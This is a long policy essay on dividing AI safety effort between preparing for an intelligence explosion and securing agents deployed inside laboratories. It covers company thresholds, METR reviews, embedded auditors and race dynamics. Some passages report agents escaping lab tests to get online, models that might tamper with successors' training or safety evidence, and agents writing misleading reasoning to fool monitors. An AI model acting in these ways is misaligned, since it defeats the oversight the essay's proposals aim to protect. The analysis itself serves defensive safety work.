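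Yang's ranking would be a useful addition because the amount of research an agent does is a poor guide to how much it can affect later systems. An agent that does very little research might still be able to edit the evaluator used to judge everyone else's work. It would rank very high on Yang's scale but low on one based on its share of the work. Regulators would need to know both what AI does in a laboratory and what it can change.

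They would also need measurements, since companies can move from one level to the next gradually. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from capability benchmarks. These may not reflect how much research AI does in practice, whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether oversight keeps pace. One simple measure would be the share of changes that a person examines before they take effect. If that share fell from 80% to 20% in six months, the laboratory would have closed several links, even if its written policy still required human review.

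### Auditors, isolation and a speed limit

GovAI's paper starts from the danger of an intelligence explosion, but many of its proposals concern how companies deploy AI inside their own laboratories. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports their warning that people may have little time to act.

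They want governments to place auditors inside the leading AI companies. The companies would also have to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. This would address the problem that outsiders can't see internal deployment. But the auditors would need to be able to share what they found, which Anthropic's redactions partly prevented METR from doing.

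GovAI's paper also proposes that companies do AI research in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no physical connection to the internet. Monitors would watch the riskiest experiments and be able to shut them down. A physically isolated network would have blocked the route OpenAI's agents took to get online in July. But people would still have to bring in data and take out results, so a new training method could carry a hidden fault out of the laboratory even if no agent escaped.

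A speed limit on the growth of capabilities would address the shortage of time. For example, if safety researchers need six months to do the work that each year of ordinary progress requires, they can keep up with at most twice the ordinary pace. A government might set the limit there and raise it as safety work gets faster. According to Huxiu's review, Pachocki has said that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly.

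The problem is deciding what to measure. A limit based on pretraining loss might have stopped OpenAI in early 2026, while one based on broad capability indices probably would not have, because those indices showed no sudden change. Inspectors could enforce a minimum testing period more easily, since they would mainly need to know when a company finished training a model and when it began using it. But a company could respond by making larger improvements in each generation.

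### Races between states

All these controls depend on somebody being willing and able to impose them. A government may decide that waiting is too risky for its laboratories if a rival's laboratories won't wait. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. He then uses game theory to analyse whether one party should start it when another faces the same choice.

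An invented example shows why this is hard. Two states must each decide whether to start fully automated AI research. Each programme has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that destroys both states. For each state, a disaster is worth 0, losing the race 0.5, winning it 1, and both states waiting 0.9. If both start and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the average result for one state, both at this level of risk and if better safety work reduces the risk from each programme to 5%.

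| Choice | Rival waits, 20% risk | Rival starts, 20% risk | Rival waits, 5% risk | Rival starts, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Start | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

If starting carries a 20% risk of disaster, each state prefers to wait if it is confident that the other will wait, and to start if it is not. An agreement to wait could work as long as each side could check that the other was keeping it. If the risk is 5%, each state does better by starting, whatever the other does. Both therefore start and get 0.68 each, though both would be better off if they both waited. The total risk of disaster is then nearly 10%, compared with zero if the 20% risk had led both to wait.

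With other numbers, safer research would be better for everyone. The example only shows that making each laboratory safer doesn't necessarily make the race safer, and may remove a reason for restraint. Safety researchers should still make the loop safer, because a state may start one anyway, but people also need to work on agreements that make waiting worthwhile.

GovAI's paper warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict. It recommends that governments clarify how deterrence would apply during an explosion, share information about incidents, and develop tools for verifying an agreement before they need one. Clark (2026) describes a similar proposal from the research organisation RAND in *Import AI 473*. Because nobody knows how the next phase of AI progress will go, RAND advises the United States to keep its options open, partly by investing in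 verification technology and emergency plans. But RAND's strategy also aims to secure an American advantage, and a rival might see these preparations as a reason to hurry.

### Capabilities nobody foresaw

Careful control of the research loop also doesn't help much if the loop works as intended and produces something people are not ready for. Agents might discover a cheap way to make a new kind of weapon while working on an approved chemistry project. Even if the goal, experiments and evaluation were all sound, the evaluator might pass the result because nobody had written a test for that danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts many such developments, including races for resources in space and digital beings that deserve moral consideration.

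In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues handle this by preparing only for capabilities that could plausibly arise as developers scale up AI over the next several steps, and leaving more powerful ones until later. That is sensible while each step takes a year or more. At ten times the pace, those more powerful capabilities may be only a few months away, and a single surprising discovery could undermine their assumption that capabilities grow without large jumps.

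Isolation and waiting periods help somewhat, because they can keep an unknown capability inside the laboratory for a while without anyone having to predict the danger. But somebody still has to recognize the capability before the company releases it. GovAI's paper recommends that governments write emergency plans for major cyber and biological incidents, labour market disruption, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI. Those plans would be valuable, but they cover dangers that people have already thought of.

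## Have the priorities of laboratories, researchers and governments moved?

Concern about intelligence explosions and concern about agents and deployment both grew in 2026. Two leading companies had already shifted their safety rules towards automated AI research before then. The clearest change is that people now worry much more about agents working inside AI companies, where the two concerns overlap.

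### What would count as evidence

Expressions of concern are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of anyone's priorities. Better evidence comes from the thresholds at which companies have promised to act, the tests evaluators run, how organisations divide money and staff, what researchers choose to study, and what laws require.

Even a real change in research topics may not mean that anyone has changed their mind about where the danger lies. If companies sold ten times as many agents in a year, the number of papers on agent safety might triple because researchers had more agents to study and more failures to explain, whether or not they found Drexler's argument convincing. There would be better evidence of the argument's influence if organisations gave it as their reason for changing priorities, or changed them before the products arrived. Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner,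 but the companies mostly give other reasons for changing their rules.

Budgets can also be hard to interpret. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes three main lines of work for 2026 (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring) and says each could make good use of about $5 million. The capabilities work covers both autonomy and automating AI research, so even a detailed budget might not show how much METR spends on each. One organisation's fundraising target is also weak evidence about the rest of the field.

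### What researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many also called it the main driver of AI risk, but the count of 20 covers only the first claim.

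The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would amplify every other danger. In 17 interviews, participants feared that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six participants raised the concentration of power. Participants who thought acceleration would make every danger worse presumably included misuse and badly supervised agents, so these answers don't show that they opposed studying deployment.

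Of the twenty participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend. The usual reasons given for keeping models internal were competition and scarce computing power. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might produce research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries.

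Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to produce groundbreaking ideas. All the company participants said they discussed the subject regularly at work. One PhD student said that raising it in academia could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers thought they were better informed because they had watched from the inside as predictions of slow progress failed. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. People who believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies.

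The sample probably overstates concern among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviewers also asked people to compare this risk with others only after a long conversation about it. A single round of interviews can't show whether views have changed, and this one took place before most of the 2026 evidence on research speed.

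Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that, if crossed, would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that the more precisely someone defines a limit, the less relevant it is to an intelligence explosion. Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic has had some of the same trouble with its own limits. In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, one trigger for stricter safeguards was a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, which is a test of autonomy. In October 2024, Anthropic made this a checkpoint that only prompted further testing and preparation, because it no longer thought such abilities justified the stricter safeguards. The same update added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

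OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* replaced "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement" as a main risk category, and moved long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research. So both companies gave automated research more weight while agents were becoming commercial products.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest in December. One of its thresholds concerns the use in high-stakes settings of misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and deceive. Whether a model falls under the threshold can therefore depend on the job it is given, which is how proponents of studying deployment think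 about risk. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

A separate threshold covers automated research. A company's models cross it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, "effective" computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, with a threefold gain from more computing power multiplied by a threefold gain from better algorithms. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of roughly 81-fold.

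Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. One problem was what to do if AI doubled the speed of research while good ideas became twice as hard to find. Overall progress would continue at the same pace, though without AI it would be half as fast. Anthropic decided this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is reasonable for a warning about an explosion, but it means a company could hand over most of its research to AI agents without crossing the threshold. The risks of relying on those agents would then fall mainly under the threshold for high-stakes settings.

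The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets thresholds for automated research. When a model reaches one, the company wants a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before large-scale internal use as well as before public release.

| Framework | Automated AI research | Autonomy or deployment | What crossing a threshold triggers |
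|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI can replace the whole research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Systems that people rely on, with sensitive access, could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | For research: full logging of AI development, security projects, alignment tests and outside review. For deployment: a public account of the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk |
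| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: AI is worth a strong mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: AI research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A research topic, with no fixed threshold | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Exploratory: a model can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | For research: stronger security and a safety case. For autonomy: monitoring of the model's reasoning |

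All three companies therefore have definite thresholds for automated research, while their rules on autonomy are less settled. Of the companies' thresholds, Anthropic's for high-stakes settings depends most directly on how people use a system.

Crossing a threshold may change less than the threshold's wording suggests. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, such as making even a company's chief executive unable to get around the rules on internal use of its models. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because careful companies that paused might fall behind careless ones. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals can make a good case for their own safety.

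Companies also have commercial reasons to pay attention to automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down alone. Anthropic's growing interest in automated research reflects both concern about safety and a desire to do more of this research.

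### Is Anthropic over its own threshold?

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* keeps that finding.

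Some of the problems were in the staff survey that Anthropic relied on. The sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In its main argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A company that waits for full automation may therefore miss much of the danger.

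METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The mistake did little harm because Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, but the same reasoning could falsely reassure people about a stronger model. METR recommended that Anthropic look for leading indicators, which would show acceleration earlier.

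Anthropic's next report, in August, gave more attention to deployment as well. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". More than sixty of the 186 pages in the *Risk Report* (2026) discuss that risk and measures against it, including isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and monitoring of agents. The report claims that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when Anthropic does.

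In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

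On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling.

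Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when people built the tested models, and a company that waits for the scores will respond late. Anthropic had already admitted in its 2 November filing that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

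The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic takes acceleration seriously, but it is too early to tell how much the company will change as a result. Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have examined both concerns. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether such agents might start operating without their developer's authorization. The study is about deployment, but at the companies where an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

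Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. The assessment relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with a staff member, and answers to questions about the model's abilities and the controls on it. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. In one, an agent carried out open-ended research and wrote a report. Another was a limited version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

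Evaluators usually worked under terms that gave the company a lot of control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't block or redact anything, but readers had to trust that it would also have allowed a more critical review to be published.

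Anthropic announced different terms in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the arrangement to having examiners work inside a bank. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

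Placing assessors inside companies is probably the most useful change of the year for either concern, because they can examine both how fast a company's research is going and what its agents are allowed to do. Transparency is still far from full. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on research speed, though METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk.

### Governments

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments that the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors and internal controls could help with dangers from the way agents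 are designed and deployed and with those from an intelligence explosion, depending on what the standards require.

The accord came one day after GovAI's paper on intelligence explosions, which also called for outside scrutiny of AI companies. The paper is unlikely to have influenced the accord, because six companies and a government could hardly have negotiated it in a day. Both were more likely responses to the same months of public concern. As Olson notes, Axios had recently revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

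American officials have also begun work specifically on agents. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports technical standards and shared protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. This is close to what Tomašev and colleagues want for networks of agents. Such standards would help a company identify whose agent had placed an order, but would do little to slow a laboratory's research.

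California has gone further on internal deployment. SB 53, a law passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both concerns. It helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research, the ability to operate autonomously, tool use and a lack of human oversight among the possible sources of serious risk. Developers have to consider these together. This approach is well suited to assessing agents, though the code isn't a technical standard for building them.

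### Did both concerns grow together in 2026?

If both concerns grew, the same organisations should have done more about each during the year. Anthropic fits this pattern well. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, twice revised its threshold for automated research, and then announced that it had met that threshold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also said, in an October roadmap, that policies to stop the deployment of dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development.

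Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also combines the two concerns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Drexler could agree with most of that, but the essay is part of a campaign to control how fast AI advances. The company's priorities are less clear from its conduct than from its statements. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls for a slowdown with the company's roughly doubled pace of development.

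METR also did more on both, with its pilot study of internal agents and its assessments of research speed. But Anthropic and METR publish unusually detailed accounts of their safety work, so they may not be typical. The evidence from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and governments is thinner, and some of it is from 2025. All three companies already had rules on automated research before 2026. Neither concern was new, so the hypothesis holds up best as a claim about how much attention they received.

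Both concerns also grew because agents improved, so their growth doesn't show that one group of researchers persuaded another. An agent that can work for many hours without help can run experiments, which makes automated research more plausible, and can break into another company's systems, which makes failures in deployment more serious. The incidents of July 2026 probably strengthened both concerns, because the agents escaped from tests inside a laboratory.

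Figures on staff and computing power would be a better test of priorities, since a company can write more about both risks while putting nearly all its resources into building stronger models. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment.

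## How should safety effort be divided between the two?

Richard Ngo thought technical researchers should concentrate on unified agents with open-ended goals, even if collections of AI services became superintelligent first. In *Comments on CAIS*, he argued that such agents would eventually overtake the services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and push harder to improve themselves. He didn't trust global coordination to stop people from building them. He also expected them to be much more dangerous, and a large risk is generally easier to reduce by a given number of percentage points than a small one. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths.

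This comparison ignores how much effort each cut takes. If the first takes a hundred researchers and the second takes ten, each researcher removes 0.05 points from the large risk or 0.45 from the small one. Ngo allowed for this, saying his conclusion holds unless research on services is "significantly more tractable", meaning that the same effort removes a larger share of the risk. With his figures, the share would have to be more than ten times as large. He was less confident of this claim than of his others.

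A difference that big is possible when researchers can experiment on one kind of system but can only theorize about the other. Ngo was comparing two kinds of system, and companies now sell general agents, so research on architecture and deployment already covers some of what he wanted people to study. The choice today is between work that relies on having time to learn from failures and preparation for a period when there may be too little time to do that. The likelihood of each scenario therefore matters as well as the size of the risk.

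### An example with two scenarios

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. A funder can put one unit of effort, perhaps a hundred people for a year, into either architecture and deployment or preparing for an explosion. In relative terms, a unit of architecture and deployment work cuts the fast-takeoff risk by 2% and the slow-takeoff risk by 10%, while a unit of explosion preparation cuts them by 4% and 1% respectively.

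| One unit of effort | Points removed in a fast takeoff | Points removed in a slow takeoff | Average if the chance of a fast takeoff is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and deployment | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Explosion preparation | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

A unit of architecture work removes an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1.0, or 0.94 points of risk. This is more than a unit of intelligence-explosion work removes, even though the fast scenario contributes 12 points to the total risk (30% of 40) and the slow one only 7 (70% of 10). Architecture work has the higher average because slow takeoff is more likely here and each unit removes a large share of the risk in that scenario.

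The two kinds of work are equally valuable if the chance of a fast takeoff is about 53%, and forecasts differ so much that a reasonable person could put the chance higher or lower. The choice also depends on how much each kind of work achieves. At a 30% chance, preparation would still be more valuable if each unit cut the fast-takeoff risk by a little over 7% instead of 4%. Nobody has measured how much either kind of work achieves, so two people with the same forecast could reasonably choose different priorities.

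### Why a mixture does better

The example covers only the first unit of effort, and later units usually achieve less. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. Each doubling of resources then adds about the same amount, so an extra unit is worth half as much once the total has doubled. The funder Open Philanthropy has also tended to treat the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. This is a rule of thumb, but it is more realistic than assuming that later projects achieve as much as the first.

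Suppose the second unit in each area is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The second unit of architecture work then removes 0.47 points, less than the 0.55 from the first unit of preparation. A funder with ten units removes about 2.75 points by spending them all on architecture, and about 3.45 by spending six on architecture and four on preparation.

The best use of a funder's next unit of effort also depends on what others are already doing. If they have spent nine units on architecture and one on preparation, the next unit removes about 0.09 points if spent on architecture and 0.28 if spent on preparation. The funder should then choose preparation, even though architecture deserves the larger share overall. If the imbalance were reversed, the next unit should go to architecture. A funder therefore needs to know how the field divides its effort now, but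 laboratories publish very little about how they divide theirs.

A mixture of approaches protects people best when its parts fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) observe that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions, and ask whether techniques fail independently or together. As Drexler's critics also argue, extra safeguards add little if they share a weakness. For example, software that reads an agent's reasoning and an AI that reviews its results might both fail if the agent learned to write misleading explanations, but a physical barrier around its network would still work.

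Some projects help in both scenarios, which can change the best way to divide effort. Suppose that one unit of effort on a test that agents can't tamper with cuts the fast-takeoff risk by 3% and the slow-takeoff risk by 8%. This work is second best in each scenario, but it is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff between about 33% and 64%.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | First unit of architecture work | First unit of explosion preparation | First unit of a project useful in both | Best split between architecture and preparation |
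|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 80:20 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 63:37 |
| 53% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 50:50 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 43:57 |

The shared project is also a safe choice for someone who doesn't trust their own forecast. It is never more than 0.14 points behind the best option in the table, while a funder who chose preparation when the chance was really 10% would be 0.73 behind. The best split between the other two changes fairly gradually with the forecast, so people who disagree strongly about takeoff may still agree on much of a budget.

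### Scenarios that leave no time later

So far, the example ignores the work other people will do in future. Cotton-Barratt's main argument is that this later work is a reason to focus now on dangers that might come early. If a danger is decades away, many more people will work on it before it arrives, so a year of work today adds little to the total. If it is close, only today's researchers can help.

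Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at human-level AI that arrives within twenty years with work aimed at AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. In the first model, the relative value of the early work is the product of three ratios:

(likelihood of early AI ÷ likelihood of late AI) × (relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ its relevance to late AI) × (total work late AI will receive ÷ total work early AI will receive)

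The median estimates from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra year of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on late AI, although late AI seemed more than four times as likely.

In a second model, work done now attracts more work later, so a 1% increase in the effort so far makes every later total 1% higher. The extra years are then no longer a reason to neglect late AI, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much, which made early work worth 0.22 × 3, or about two-thirds as much as late work. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and concluded that both problems deserved attention, with a slight case for more work on early AI. The individual estimates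 varied enough to reverse the result.

These models concern when AI arrives, but the reasoning also applies to how fast it then improves. Suppose the figures in the two-scenario example hold when both scenarios receive the same total work. If a slow takeoff gives later researchers time to do three times as much work, a unit of work done now is worth only a third as much in that scenario. At a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, architecture work then removes about 0.47 points and preparation about 0.50, so preparation moves slightly ahead.

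An early takeoff is also more likely to be fast, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). AI can improve software more quickly than it can expand chip production, and companies will probably automate the software work first. If each improvement in AI turns out to be hard, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. But a late takeoff could still be fast. One that began in 2035 and lasted six months would leave nearly a decade to negotiate treaties beforehand.

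Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is one reason not to abandon slow projects. Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years after the essay. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be focusing on it too much. He gives the example of a new book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

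Someone who expects laboratories to automate AI research within two years would apply a much bigger discount. In a later interview, summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord allows that a five-year project might lose up to half its value, but argues that the loss would still be worth accepting if the project could achieve ten times as much as a quick one. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible enough to prepare for now.

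Oscar Delaney leans the other way in *What timelines to act on*, suggesting a focus on arrival dates somewhat earlier than the median, partly because it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. If AI takes longer than expected, a team that wrote emergency procedures still has time to start a research programme, but a team that has spent three years building a university department can't turn it into an emergency response in a month. Delaney notes an exception for work such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end.

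### Problems to leave to advanced AI

A sceptic might answer that most preparation for an intelligence explosion can wait. If superintelligent AI has the wrong goals, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it has the right goals, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today helps only until AI can search much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late in an explosion.

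They think the argument fails when a problem arises before AI can help with it. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a government or an AI company. The later superintelligence would then belong to that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

It also fails when an opportunity closes early. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could agree now that whoever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Once one has won, it has no reason to sign. Such a promise is already very hard to make credible, and it gets harder as the likely winner becomes clear. Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, and better AI wouldn't necessarily speed that up much.

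Some kinds of preparation determine whether people get useful help from AI at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. A government could revise its purchasing rules, arrange secure access and train staff before an emergency. If it waits, its officials may have to make the most important decisions of an intelligence explosion with worse AI advice than the public can get.

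Safety research itself is easier to hand over to AI in part. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a badly incomplete research programme can be valuable in a fast takeoff, because people can ask AIs to continue it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Theoretical work that looks too slow for a fast takeoff may therefore still be useful in one, provided that people can trust the AIs to finish it.

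Timing the handover involves a trade-off. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reconstructs an argument that developers should slow down fairly late, because more capable AI will do more useful safety work for them. The argument assumes that developers can keep the risk relatively low until then, which depends on isolation, monitoring and narrow permissions. Research on architecture and deployment therefore also helps determine how much safety work people can get from AI during an intelligence explosion.

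### Could early work be wasted?

People who prepare early may prepare for the wrong thing. Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). A researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer may learn that another danger was more urgent, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI companies would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. For these reasons, Ord thought specific research done at that time might plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

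The history of the field partly supports this objection. The Singularity Institute studied idealized programs that rewrite their own code, but companies eventually built agents by connecting language models to tools. The objection also applies to architecture work. Drexler's plan for catching mistakes with many different critics is harder to carry out now that one general model can fill all the roles.

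Ord, however, favored starting early on work that people can redirect. Money, trained researchers and political influence remain useful if the problem turns out to look different, and the earlier researchers discover that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the fewer years they waste. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people to the field might produce a hundred hours of later work. He also accepted some early research on specific risks, for example to find out whether a risk was credible. Research with many steps that must happen in order may also need an early start, though he was unsure how early.

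The objection to specific research is weaker now than it was in 2014, when Ord relied on surveys that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Laboratories already use AI agents for research, so people can test safeguards on an early version of the process they are worried about. But they still know very little about how a superintelligent system would be built, so a project is a better use of effort if it doesn't depend on details that are likely to change. For example, a disconnected network can contain many kinds of model, while software that reads a model's reasoning works only as long as the model reasons in words.

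### Sorting the projects

The table sorts some concrete projects by the kind of takeoff in which they would help most. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and a few projects could reasonably go in a different category.

| Useful mainly in | Project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A slow takeoff | Liability rules and insurance for networks of agents | Courts and insurers need years of cases to learn from |
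| A slow takeoff | Repeated rounds of auditing and retraining a model | Developers need time to find the cause of each failure before they try again |
| A slow takeoff | New research fields and student training | Most of the benefit comes after five years or more |
| A fast takeoff | Emergency plans with agreed triggers | Governments would have no time to write them once research accelerated |
| A fast takeoff | Methods for verifying limits on AI research between states | States are most tempted to race when a lead of a few months could be decisive |
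| A fast takeoff | Legal limits on who can command powerful AI | A small group could seize power before courts or voters responded |
| A fast takeoff | Secure access to the latest AI for officials | Officials would have to make complicated decisions unusually quickly |
| Both | Isolation, narrow permissions and logs for agents inside laboratories | They contain ordinary accidents and also keep automated research under control |
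| Both | Tests and evaluators that agents can't change | Faulty results could mislead customers or shape the next generation of models |
| Both | Outside assessors with access to internal systems | They can examine what agents are allowed to do and how fast research is going |
| Both | Keeping AI reasoning readable | People can discover a bad plan before an agent carries it out |

Repeated auditing is hard to assign to either side. In a 2025 plan, Anthropic describes auditing a model during training, roughly identifying the cause of any warning sign, rewinding training as far as necessary and trying again. Rounds that take months would be too slow if AI progress became ten times faster. AI could shorten the rounds and make the method more useful in a fast takeoff, but only if developers could rely on it to find the causes of warning signs.

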